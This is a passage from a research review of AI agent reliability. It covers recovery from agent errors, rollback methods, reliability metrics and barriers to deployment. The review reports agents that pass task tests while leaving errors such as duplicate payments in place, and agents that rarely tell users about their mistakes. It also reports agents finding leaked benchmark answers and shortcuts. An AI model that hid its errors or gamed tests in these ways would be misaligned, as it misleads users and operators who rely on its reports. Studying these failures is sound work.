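Checks and votes will not catch every mistake, and the harm from those that get through depends on what happens next. An agent that changes the wrong booking wastes a little time if it reverses the change a minute later, but it may leave a passenger without a seat if it carries on.

### Five parts of recovery

Suppose a passenger named Anna Berg asks an airline's agent to move her flight from Friday to Saturday, and the agent moves a different Anna Berg's booking. Recovering from this error has five parts.

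| Part | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Noticing the error | See that the booking reference doesn't match |
| Correcting it | Move the stranger's booking back to Friday |
| Completing the task | Move the customer's own booking to Saturday |
| Restoring the outside world | Refund the change fee that the stranger's card has already paid, and correct the email she has received |
| Telling the user | Explain the mix-up to the customer |

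An agent can complete some parts of recovery without the others. It might finish the customer's request but leave the stranger's booking wrong, or admit the mistake and fix nothing. A "recovery rate" therefore means little unless the tester specifies which parts it covers. The Princeton metrics do not cover recovery. Retrying after a tool fault is simpler, because the tool usually reports the failure.

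### Undoing and compensating

An airline can restore a booking fairly easily because the record is in its own system, but the stranger can't have her Friday seat back if the airline sells it before anyone notices the mistake. Other effects are permanent. Nobody can unsend an email, take back a password that an agent has posted on a public website, or restore a deleted file that has no backup.

When an operator can't reverse an action, they can instead compensate for it with a new one. Database engineers have a standard pattern for this, called a saga, in which a programmer divides a long transaction into steps and writes a compensating action for each. If an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then fails to book a car, the program cancels the hotel and then the flight. This is rarely a perfect reversal, since the hotel may keep a fee and the airline's refund may take days. *Always-On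 Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other records between tasks, points out that sagas assume someone has written a compensating action and that the original state can be reconstructed.

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint (a saved copy of its state) can itself cause damage. Suppose the agent pays a refund and then crashes, and the operator restores it from a checkpoint made just before the payment. The restored agent has no record of the refund, so it pays again. Ding and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to log outside effects separately so that a restored agent reads the logged result instead of sending the request again.

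Database administrators judge recovery by how long it takes, how much data it loses and how often it works. If a booking database makes a backup every midnight, crashes at 3 p.m. and is running again by 5 p.m., the recovery time is two hours and the loss is 15 hours of bookings. Administrators usually set limits for both in advance, known as the recovery-time objective and the recovery-point objective. Hourly backups would cut the loss to an hour at most but wouldn't speed up the restoration. The success rate is the share of attempted recoveries that end in the intended state.

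These measures need some adapting for agents. Staff notice a crashed database at once, but an agent's mistaken change to a booking may go unnoticed for weeks, so recovery time should be measured from the error, not from its discovery. After weeks of new bookings, restoring the database would also erase thousands of correct records, so someone has to repair the wrong one by hand.

Researchers have rarely measured recovery in agents. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified for their June 2026 survey, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 with any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's records became corrupted, or what it cost, and the survey found no targets for recovery time or lost state. The 27 works also cover three different operations: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished series of steps, and undoing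 an outside effect such as a payment. The last is the hardest and rarest. The survey concentrates on agents with lasting memory, so it doesn't cover all research on rollback. It does mention some early attempts at measurement, including one that adapts the engineering metric "mean time to recovery" to agents.

### Resuming from a real mistake

The most detailed measurements so far come from *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, November 2026). Most earlier tests of recovery inserted an artificial fault, such as a failed function, which the agent could hardly miss. An agent's own mistakes tend not to trigger an error message. If it turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, for example, the system reports success. *SecondChance* therefore collected errors that agents had made on their own.

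Ten models first attempted tasks in three simulated environments: customer service in telecoms and banking, series of requests that require tool calls, and personal apps. Software compared each change the agents made with a reference solution and flagged the differences. From these, the researchers selected 129 errors by a fixed procedure that took no account of whether any model later recovered. For each error they saved the conversation and the state of the environment immediately afterwards. Twelve models then resumed from these saved points, with four levels of help:

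- no help
- a notice that an earlier action was wrong
- the location of the wrong action
- a repair plan, which explains what the action changed, how to undo it if a way is known, and when to involve the user

To recover completely, the agent must correct the error, leave protected data intact and finish the task. In the customer-service tasks, it must also achieve what the user wanted, follow company policy, make no false claims and tell the user about the error.

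| Help | Best model, error corrected | Best model, complete recovery | All models, error corrected | All models, complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did best, but it had a slight advantage because it did not attempt the personal-app tasks, where agents given a plan recovered least often. Telling agents that an error had occurred, or which action was wrong, barely changed how often most models recovered, so failure to notice the error can't be the whole problem.

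The rates are low partly because some errors may have had no fix. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues found and carried out a working fix for 57 of the 129 errors and proved that no fix existed for 15. The other 57 remained uncertain. GPT-6.1-sol faced 75 errors, 37 with a known fix, and completed 20 recoveries with a repair plan. That is 27% of all its errors and 54% of those with a known fix. The 54% is a fairer measure of the agent's skill, though an operator would experience something closer to the 27%. In the two environments that all 12 models attempted, half of the models completed fewer than 10% of recoveries even among errors with a known fix.

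The results also show that an agent can succeed at some of the five parts of recovery and fail at others. With a repair plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the 38 customer-service errors but completed no recoveries, because it never achieved what the user had asked for. In the personal apps, agents passed the task's own test in 84 runs but left the original error, sometimes a duplicate payment, in place in 40 of them. A benchmark that checks only task success would have counted all 84 runs as successes.

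Agents also differed in how often they told the user about the error. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol mentioned the error in 74% of its customer-service runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61% of runs and corrected it in none. An admission is still useful to an operator because it alerts someone who may be able to fix the problem.

In 13 of the 84 tool-call runs in which an agent with a plan corrected an error, the agent later undid the correction. For errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 model calls per complete recovery and Llama-3.3-70B needed 415, including the calls made in failed attempts.

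In 30 of the recorded runs, Dokme and colleagues checked after each step whether the error was still fixable. In nine runs, they could identify exactly when the error became unfixable, and each time it was when the agent took the mistaken action. Another 14 errors were still fixable when the run ended. Better recovery skills would help only with errors that remain fixable. To avoid the nine unfixable errors, the operator would have had to prevent the mistaken action, for example by requiring approval beforehand.

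Each model had one attempt at each error with each level of help, and most of the errors with known fixes were simple and affected a single field. All the fixable customer-service errors came from just 14 telecoms tasks. The percentages could therefore change substantially with other tasks, but notices did not help in any of the three environments.

### Why another study found far more recovery

A month earlier, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) had reported much better results in *When to Intervene?*. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors from 1,259 recorded runs. Agents repaired 54.8% of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors in web tasks within the same run and without help. The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though one took 78.

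| | SecondChance | ReInBench |
|---|---|---|
| Errors included | Wrong changes to stored data | Any misstep, including wasted moves |
| Who attempts the repair | Usually a different model from the one that erred | The agent that made the error |
| What counts as recovery | Error corrected, no damage, task finished, and the user told if there is one | The error, or the obstacle it created, is gone |
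| Recovery without help | 16% for the best model | 54.8% desktop, 32.8% web |

SecondChance's stricter definition of success explains only a small part of the gap. If we count corrections alone, its best model still reaches 21% without help, and the average is 2%.

The choice of errors probably matters more. In one ReInBench example, an agent looking for a flight types "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. The mistake has no lasting effect, and the next screen shows that something is wrong. Another agent might switch back and forth between two product pages until it picks one, which ends the error whether or not the agent recognised the loop. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the annotators found no sign that the agent had noticed its error. SecondChance includes only errors that leave wrong data behind, so it excludes such harmless detours.

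The two studies also used different models, and it's unclear whether taking over another model's work makes recovery harder or easier, because nobody has yet tested the same models both ways. For now, the ReInBench figures are a reasonable guide to how often an agent gets back on course, and the SecondChance figures to how often it cleans up the effects of its mistakes, which an airline has more reason to worry about.

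Agents can repair every error and still fail the task. In ReInBench, they completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Duan and colleagues conclude that self-recovery can support task completion, which is plausible, but easy tasks would also lead to both more repairs and more completions. The low completion rate after partial repair suggests that one remaining error is often enough to make a task fail.

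If many errors disappear within two steps, an operator who intervenes after every error will often interrupt an agent that was about to recover. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict which desktop errors would persist, based on up to five recent steps. It identified 59% to 75% of the persistent errors, depending on the model, and roughly three in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

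The evidence on whether intervention works is better. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for agents that are stuck or whose reasoning doesn't fit what they have observed, then gives them advice drawn from earlier successful repairs. The researchers copied 200 runs at the point where the monitor would step in and continued each with and without the advice. Agents recovered in 60.5% of runs with advice and 33.5% without. The final score was higher with advice in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101. Both copies started from the same state, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the difference. A language model judged whether each agent had recovered, and people agreed with 81.8% of the judgements they checked.

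However, unnecessary interventions can make an agent perform worse. When the monitor intervened without checking whether the agent needed help, the average score on a shopping benchmark fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 of an agent with no monitor.

### Winning is not the same as working

An operator may have several ways to respond to an error, such as retrying the step, verifying the result or handing the task to another agent. One way to choose is to try each from the same saved point and record which does best. In September 2026, Xu, Yang and colleagues proved in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* that this record can't show whether the winning response actually works, even if the same response wins in repeated trials.

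Suppose response A succeeds 90% of the time and response B 80%. In a harder situation, A succeeds 20% of the time and B 10%. If we try each response once, the possible results have these probabilities:

| Result | Rates of 0.9 and 0.8 | Rates of 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| B wins | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Tie | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The columns are identical. A tie nearly always means that both responses succeeded in the easy situation and that both failed in the hard one, but a record of winners doesn't distinguish between the two. More trials don't help, because for any success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the rates $1-p_2$ and $1-p_1$ produce exactly the same pattern of wins and ties. The record lacks the average success rate, which is 0.85 in the easy situation and 0.15 in the hard one.

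Xu and colleagues took 12 failed tasks from a recovery benchmark and had three versions of GPT-5.6 try three responses to each, eight times over. For the Luna version, two independent trials agreed on the best response 85.4% of the time, yet the chosen responses succeeded in only 1.4% of later attempts. Whenever the trials agreed, every response had failed in both, so all three had tied for best. Responses chosen by agreement succeeded in 1.3% of later attempts, compared with 6.5% for those chosen by average result.

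More than half of the 864 attempts failed because the model didn't follow the required format, so the 1.4% probably understates how well these models can repair errors, though this doesn't affect the proof. As with outcome consistency, the remedy is to report the success rate as well, which requires no further testing because the tester has already recorded the successes.

### How checkpoint and rollback work

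Some systems save an agent's state as it works so that it can return to an earlier point, but it is hard to decide what the agent should remember afterwards. Suppose an agent in a simulated laboratory pours its only sample of a chemical into the wrong beaker. Reflecting on the mistake shows the agent what went wrong but doesn't restore the sample. If the agent instead returns to the earlier point without any memory of the mistake, it may pour the sample into the same beaker again.

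Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, combine the two approaches in a system that works as follows:

1. Before every action, the system saves the state of the environment and the agent's history.
2. A reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions, examines the run whenever the agent asks for a rollback. It also does so every four to eight steps, and sooner if the last review raised concerns.
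3. If the reviewer decides that the run has gone wrong, the model looks for the stretch of the run that contains the cause.
4. Within that stretch, it picks the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle is absent, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible.
5. The model writes down what the abandoned steps revealed, such as how a tool behaves or why the attempt failed. It leaves out claims about the present, such as "the sample is in the beaker", because the rollback will make them false.
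6. The system restores the environment and the history, adds the notes and lets the agent continue.

They tested this on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and GAIA's general assistant tasks. The table gives the average success rate across the three.

| Model | No recovery method | Reflection (Reflexion) | Earlier rollback method (GA-Rollback) | Rollback with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
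| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

Rollback can make an agent perform worse. The earlier method did so for two of the three models, and DeepSeek-V3 lost 15 percentage points. On the science tasks, that method rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for the new system. Each rollback discards work and uses some of the agent's limited steps, so rolling back too readily may be as harmful as never rolling back.

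In a further test on the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 did better with notes and rollback together than with either alone. It succeeded on 67.9% of the tasks with no recovery method, 70.5% with notes alone, 69.4% with rollback alone and 76.8% with both.

A simulated laboratory is unusually easy to restore because a program can reset it exactly. On GAIA, Yu and colleagues also restored the files the agent had created or changed, but no checkpoint can withdraw a message an agent has sent through a live website. They mainly measured whether the task succeeded, which isn't a measure of how often a rollback removed the problem that prompted it. An airline could use the method safely while an agent is still planning a change to a booking, but it would need a compensating action once the agent has charged a card or sent an email.

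### A proposed law of recoverability

*Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) proposes a formula for how well agents recover. It defines "expected recovery regret" (ERR) as the extra loss an agent suffers compared with the best possible handling of the same faults. An agent loses a point for each step that ends in an unresolved tool failure, plus up to half a point for the cost of the step. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

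Nobody knows the best possible way of handling faults, so the formula estimates regret from an "efficiency score" (ES):

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\text{RR}}{1 + 0.5\,C}, \qquad \text{ERR} \approx \frac{1-\text{ES}}{1-0.9} = 10\,(1-\text{ES})$$

RR is the "recovery rate" and $C$ is the cost of a run on a scale from 0 to 1. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu report that predicted and observed regret differ by at most 5% across four benchmarks. They call the relationship a law, by which they mean an empirical regularity.

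The reported fit is hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions. The paper calculates observed regret by comparing each recovery method with the best one tested on the same model and benchmark, so the best method has an observed regret of zero. But if that method succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 0.25, its efficiency score is 0.8 and the formula predicts a regret of 2, which is off by 100% under the paper's measure of error. The formula can be right about the best method only if that method always succeeds at no cost. The paper acknowledges that it uses the best method tested rather than the true optimum, but that doesn't remove the contradiction.

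The formula also doesn't account for when a failure happens. A method that always fails at the last of ten steps and nowhere else has a recovery rate of zero, so its predicted regret is 10. But a failure that late adds only $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ to the loss. Even if every step added the maximum loss, the total would be about 3.6, and the regret can't be larger than the total loss.

A theorem in the paper is meant to show that the efficiency score is the only suitable measure of its kind. The theorem adds little independent support for the score because it applies only to measures that already have the linear relationship with regret that the formula assumes.

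Even a formula that fitted perfectly would describe something narrower than recovery. The "recovery rate" is the share of whole runs that succeed, so an agent that never makes a mistake gets a perfect score without recovering from anything. The formula also doesn't account for whether the agent told the user. Comparing an agent with what was achievable is still a good idea. Dokme and colleagues do this more simply by checking in advance whether an error has a fix, so their standard doesn't depend on which other methods the tester included.

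## Does reliability improve on its own as models become more capable?

Rabanser and colleagues tested models released over 24 months and found that accuracy rose steeply while overall reliability improved only a little. They think that waiting for better models won't be enough to fix unreliable agents, such as an airline's erratic refund agent.

### The trend over 24 months

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench's simulated airline tasks but barely at all on GAIA's open-ended research tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they note that the difficulty of the benchmarks or the test procedure could also explain the difference. Among the components of reliability, calibration and safety improved noticeably, while outcome consistency and discrimination changed little. Models from all three companies did about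 equally well, so the researchers see an industry-wide plateau.

The 15 models include both flagships and cheap, small models, so the most useful comparison is between a model and its direct predecessor. Princeton University reports that all the models it added in 2026 were noticeably more accurate, but that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The newest model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May, and the group has not tested Claude Opus 4.8 or anything later.

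The size of the lag depends on how we measure it. The table compares the least and most accurate agents on the Princeton tracker. The last column shows how closely each score follows accuracy across all 15 agents, with 1 meaning a perfect linear relationship.

| Score | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | – |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
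| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

The second agent is 63 points more accurate than the first but only 16 points more reliable. However, the first agent already scores 0.69 for reliability, so no agent could beat it by more than 31 points. The second agent fails about three-quarters less often than the first, and its reliability falls short of 1 by about half as much. Reliability therefore still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than the raw gains suggest.

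The result also depends on how the scores are weighted, because predictability improved a lot between these two agents and consistency improved very little. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, questioned the equal weights and asked whether some of the metrics duplicate one another. On the tracker, the consistency and predictability scores have a correlation of only about 0.4, so they mostly measure different things, but the overlap with accuracy is a bigger problem.

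### The argument that capability is enough

Rabanser and colleagues dispute the view that reliability improves on its own as models become more capable, but they accept its starting point. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can state 100% confidence every time and be right. They compare this to fairness, since a classifier that makes no errors can't make more errors about one group than another. If progress leads to agents that never fail, developers could concentrate on accuracy, and reliability would follow.

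Some recent results support this view. METR's 80% time horizon nearly doubled between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and has probably grown a good deal since. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, provides more direct evidence. It compared three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, with five runs per task and far larger computing budgets than usual. The newer models usually solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

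In half of these runs, however, the agent was told whether each answer was right and could keep trying, up to 999 times. An airline can't give its agent that feedback on next week's refunds, because it doesn't have the correct answers in advance. Still, the study suggests that tests with tight limits underestimate newer models in particular, so the Princeton group's time limits may have held back models that do better with more time.

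In *New Paper*, their companion piece, Rabanser and colleagues give another reason they could be wrong. Reliability may be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. The researchers don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% reliability will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

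These assumptions lead to very different forecasts. A straight line that closes the gap in three years closes a third of it in the first year. Suppose that progress starts at the same speed but stays in proportion to the gap that remains. If $U_0$ is today's gap, the gap after $t$ years is

$$U(t) = U_0\,e^{-t/3}$$

Each tenfold reduction then takes $3\ln 10 \approx 6.9$ years. The best overall score on the tracker is 0.87, so shrinking the gap from 0.13 to 0.001 would take about 15 years. We can't tell from two years of data which curve is right, because the two look much the same at the start. The group expects each further "nine" to be as hard as the last, but it hasn't measured this.

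Rabanser and colleagues ask for three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) where an agent works autonomously and the stakes are high. In those cases, they would disagree with an operator who decided that 99% accuracy is good enough, however unpredictable the remaining 1% is. With 10,000 refunds a week, 99% accuracy means 100 mistakes a week, three nines mean ten, and five nines mean one every ten weeks.

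Their last reply is that perfect accuracy is far off and will probably remain so, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This is a good reply for models in general but weaker for the airline, whose refund requests don't get harder every year. An agent could become nearly perfect at handling them while still failing the harder benchmarks.

### What high accuracy guarantees

Rabanser and colleagues write that reliability becomes redundant only in the limit of perfect accuracy. For outcome consistency, this is too strong. Let $p_t$ be an agent's success rate on task $t$, and let $a$ be its average accuracy over all tasks. Outcome consistency is the average of $(2p_t-1)^2$, which can be split into two parts:

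$$C_{\text{out}} = (2a-1)^2 + 4\,\text{Var}(p_t)$$

A variance can't be negative, so consistency is always at least $(2a-1)^2$. An agent scores this minimum when it has the same chance of success on every task, like the erratic airline agent. An agent scores 1 when it either always succeeds or always fails at each task, like the steady one.

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible consistency | Highest possible |
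|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 |

Consistency can take any value when an agent is 50% accurate, but it has almost no room to vary at 99%. As accuracy rises above 50%, part of any gain in consistency therefore follows mathematically from the gain in accuracy. Measuring consistency separately from accuracy is most useful for agents of middling accuracy.

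Predictability is even less independent of accuracy, since the Brier score rises with accuracy even if an agent always states the same confidence. If every agent always stated 90% confidence, the score would rise from 0.32 at the weakest Princeton agent's accuracy to 0.83 at the strongest agent's, which is more than it actually rose on the tracker.

Across the 15 agents, the Brier score also accounts for about three-quarters of the increase in overall reliability that accompanies higher accuracy. This strengthens the group's main conclusion, because overall reliability rose only a little even though rising accuracy pushed it up.

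High accuracy doesn't guarantee that an agent can identify its failures. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks in which an agent must get a published paper's code running and reproduce its results. The team, which includes all six of the Princeton researchers, ran each of five agents five times, using models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs, and the more accurate ones were also more consistent.

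This result favours the opposing view, though the sample is small. The formula also made the result likely, since an agent with 93% accuracy can't score below 0.74. But the agents' average stated confidence was only 32.1%, and no agent's confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than random guessing. Their confidence tracked the number of error messages from their tools, which was unrelated to whether they succeeded. An operator who sent every low-confidence result to a person would have had staff checking mostly correct work.

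Accuracy under normal conditions also doesn't guarantee accuracy under changed ones. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models in 202,290 runs, on tasks with and without hazards in the agent's environment. The five models that did best without hazards had a success rate of 92.9%, which fell to 46.3% with hazards. That would be a robustness score of about 0.50, far below the Princeton scores for tool faults and changed formats.

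The five weakest models lost 24.5 points, about half as much. Stronger models had more successes to lose, so this doesn't show that they are more fragile. The changes in rank are better evidence that accuracy and robustness are separate. GPT-6 Astra came fifth without hazards and first with them, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from joint third to eighth.

The same study counts a task as a loss of capability if the model no longer solved it in any of four attempts, and as a loss of reliability if the model solved it only sometimes. Every model lost more capability than reliability. Rabanser and colleagues would count both losses as a lack of robustness, and therefore of reliability. On either definition, scores on the clean tasks poorly predicted performance under hazards, even when those scores were high.

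### Larger models

Only some kinds of reliability improve with model size. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but that smaller models were often at least as consistent. They attributed this to larger models having more approaches to choose from.

The lower bound offers another explanation, because it also rises as an agent's accuracy falls below 50%. At 16.7% accuracy, consistency can't be lower than 0.44. To remove this effect, we can calculate how far each agent's score lies between its lowest possible value and 1:

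$$\frac{C_{\text{out}} - (2a-1)^2}{1-(2a-1)^2}$$

The erratic airline agent scores 0 on this measure and the steady one scores 1, regardless of their accuracy. The least accurate Princeton agent drops from fifth place on ordinary consistency to twelfth. The four most accurate agents score between 0.71 and 0.80, and the other 11 score between 0.55 and 0.73. These figures are rough because the tracker averages two benchmarks, but they suggest that the best agents are somewhat steadier even after we allow for accuracy. Some of the apparent advantage of small models may come from failing the same tasks on every run.

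The comparison by size is also imprecise because the group sorts models into efficient, frontier and reasoning models rather than by number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but their advantage in reliability was smaller than their advantage in accuracy. They were not significantly more predictable on GAIA or more consistent on τ-bench, though their different temperature setting may have affected the consistency result.

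Mittal compared open models by their number of parameters and found that larger models got more individual steps right. The correlation was only 0.36, so size accounted for roughly 13% of the variation, and the gains shrank as models grew. No model got every step right except on trivial tasks. Mittal calls the measure per-step reliability, but in this report's terms it is accuracy at each step, and it doesn't show whether the models would get the same results again.

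In 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues made a stronger claim about size in their *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Rabanser and colleagues cite it as evidence that a highly capable system can be unreliable, though their own results show slow and uneven improvement rather than a general decline. The *Nature* paper also predates the ten models in the Princeton study that came out in 2025 and 2026, so it is better evidence about the history of the problem than about current agents.

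### Leaked answers and the choice of scaffold

The Princeton trend might partly reflect the tests themselves. Princeton University has closed three routes agents could use to find GAIA's answers: the answer file, the benchmark's name in file locations, and the common websites that host copies. Agents may still be able to find less common copies.

An agent that looks up an answer will probably be right every time, so the leaks could have raised consistency as well as accuracy. If better agents were also better at finding the answers, the leaks would have exaggerated progress on both. Nadgir and colleagues saw something similar in an older version of CORE-Bench, where 20 tasks allowed shortcuts that were hard to spot until agents became good enough to use them. The Princeton group reports that reliability still lagged after the repairs, so the leaks alone are unlikely to have caused the lag.

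The choice of scaffold is harder to correct for, because the group used only one for each benchmark. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.4 completed 94.9% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% in the CORE-Agent scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 completed all of them in CORE-Agent but only 82.1% in a third scaffold, OpenCode. If a scaffold can change accuracy this much, it could also change which of two models looks more reliable. The Princeton trend therefore applies to models in two scaffolds and could look different in the scaffolds that companies use.

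Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, particularly when their results differ on how much reliability has improved. However, the group chose its metrics before running the experiments, so it could not have picked them because they showed slow progress, although it later corrected the formula for outcome consistency.

### Other tasks and newer models

Khanal and colleagues also argue that capability and reliability diverge, because models rank differently on short and very long tasks. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first of ten models on tasks that take people up to five minutes, with 94.9% success, but fourth on tasks that take over two hours, with 66.7%. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on the short tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but on the longest tasks Qwen3 scored 34.3% and Llama 54.5%. A company that chose between these two by their short-task results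 could easily pick the wrong one for long tasks.

The two rankings still mostly agree, with a correlation of about 0.8. The same four models lead on both short and very long tasks, and the same two come last. In Khanal and colleagues' table, Llama 3.3 70B rises only from seventh to sixth on the longest tasks, although they write that it rises to third or fourth. Their "reliability rank" is based only on the success rate on very long tasks, so the reversals show that accuracy on short tasks is an imperfect guide to accuracy on long ones, but not whether capable models give the same result when they repeat a task.

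Repeated runs of the newest models give better evidence on that point. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested agents five times each on programming tasks in unfamiliar code. The two best models earned full credit about equally often:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 36 | 47 |
| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 15 | 9 |
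| Typical spread of scores within a task | 7.3 points | 13.6 points |

Of the tasks it fully solved at least once, GPT-6 Astra solved 42% every time, compared with 19% for Claude Opus 5.5. A programmer who can test several solutions and keep the best might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while an operator who gets only one attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1's scores varied more within tasks than either model's, by 16.9 points, but its overall benchmark score was the most stable.

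Current models with similar accuracy can therefore differ a great deal in consistency. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar spread when it repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions. Results varied on 18% of tasks for the model it calls GPT-Sol and on 46% for Sonnet. Both studies support the Princeton group's view that accuracy leaves out something important. Neither compares these models with their predecessors, so they don't support the group's view that reliability is improving slowly.

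### What would change each side's mind

Rabanser and colleagues call their findings tentative. A fairer test than the current trend would compare older and newer models that have the same accuracy on the same tasks, such as an older flagship and a newer small model that matches it. If the newer model gave more consistent results, was better at flagging its failures and was less affected by changes in wording, reliability would be improving for reasons other than accuracy.

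The Princeton group would have good reason to change its mind if several generations of models in a row made such gains on open-ended tasks, with reliability improving about as fast as accuracy. Even then, unless developers disclosed their training methods, it would be hard to tell whether they had trained for reliability or it had come as a side effect of greater capability. The group suspects that developers trained recent models for better calibration and safety, but it can't confirm this because companies keep those methods private.

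If agents reach 99% accuracy on ordinary tasks but still can't tell which ones they will fail, or still lose much of their accuracy when conditions change, that would be evidence against the view that greater capability is enough to make them reliable. Results on CORE-Bench and on tasks with hazards already suggest that it isn't enough, but both come from agents with about 93% accuracy, which fail seven times as often as an agent at 99%.

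## Is unreliability what holds deployment back, and should measurement come first?

If better models alone don't make agents reliable, unreliability could keep agents out of a lot of work for years. In their companion piece, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that it is already keeping them out, and that this is one reason agents have changed the economy only gradually while their benchmark scores have risen sharply.

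### What users and builders report

Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in Anthropic's study of over 80,000 people around the world, according to Rabanser and colleagues. The category covered hallucinations, other inaccuracies and the work of checking results. This shows that many people find unreliability a nuisance, but not that it stops companies from deploying agents. The study was about AI in general, and people who worry about a chatbot's reliability may still use it and double-check everything it writes.

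*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and carried out 20 case studies based on interviews. Of the agents in use, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to judge the agent's work. The builders named reliability as their biggest development challenge.

These results fit the idea that companies limit what agents do on their own because they don't trust them. But a ten-step limit wouldn't restrict an agent doing a short job, such as the airline's agent, which needs only four steps to handle a simple refund. The survey also probably understates other barriers, because teams whose projects ended for lack of money or legal approval had less reason to answer questions about agents in production. And the agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier.

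### Wide use and rival causes

Unreliability has evidently not stopped large companies from adopting agents. According to *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026), 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. However, a firm can scale an agent while its staff still approve everything the agent does. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit also stayed at 37%. Checking the agents' work may have offset the savings, or the projects may be too new to have affected profit.

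Programming is the clearest case of agents being widely used despite imperfect reliability, because programmers can review and test what an agent writes. The Decoder's headline about Anthropic's usage data was that agents thrive in software development and barely exist anywhere else. If so, unreliability may affect how companies use agents more than whether they use them. But programming also differs from other work in that its materials are already digital and a single programmer can adopt a new tool without reorganising a department.

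Elsewhere, reorganising work may be a larger obstacle than unreliability. Rabanser and colleagues place reliability at the stage where companies turn models into products, and human, social and organisational obstacles follow. They point to legal services, which they have argued AI won't automatically make cheaper. Even a perfect refund agent would need access to the booking system, and the airline would have to rewrite its procedures around the agent.

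Liability and cost are harder to separate from reliability. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, so a company that worries about being sued is partly worrying about errors. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) lists the price of OpenAI's newest large model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as $8 per million tokens (units of text) of input and $40 per million of output. If a refund takes 50,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output, the agent's work costs $0.60. If an employee who earns $30 an hour spends three minutes checking it, the check costs $1.50. A company might then decide that the agent is too expensive, when most of the expense comes from checking work it can't trust.

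The evidence supports the claim that unreliability discourages companies from letting agents act without supervision, but none of it shows how much of the delay each cause explains. To measure that, researchers would need records of abandoned projects as well as successful ones, including the reasons companies gave up.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

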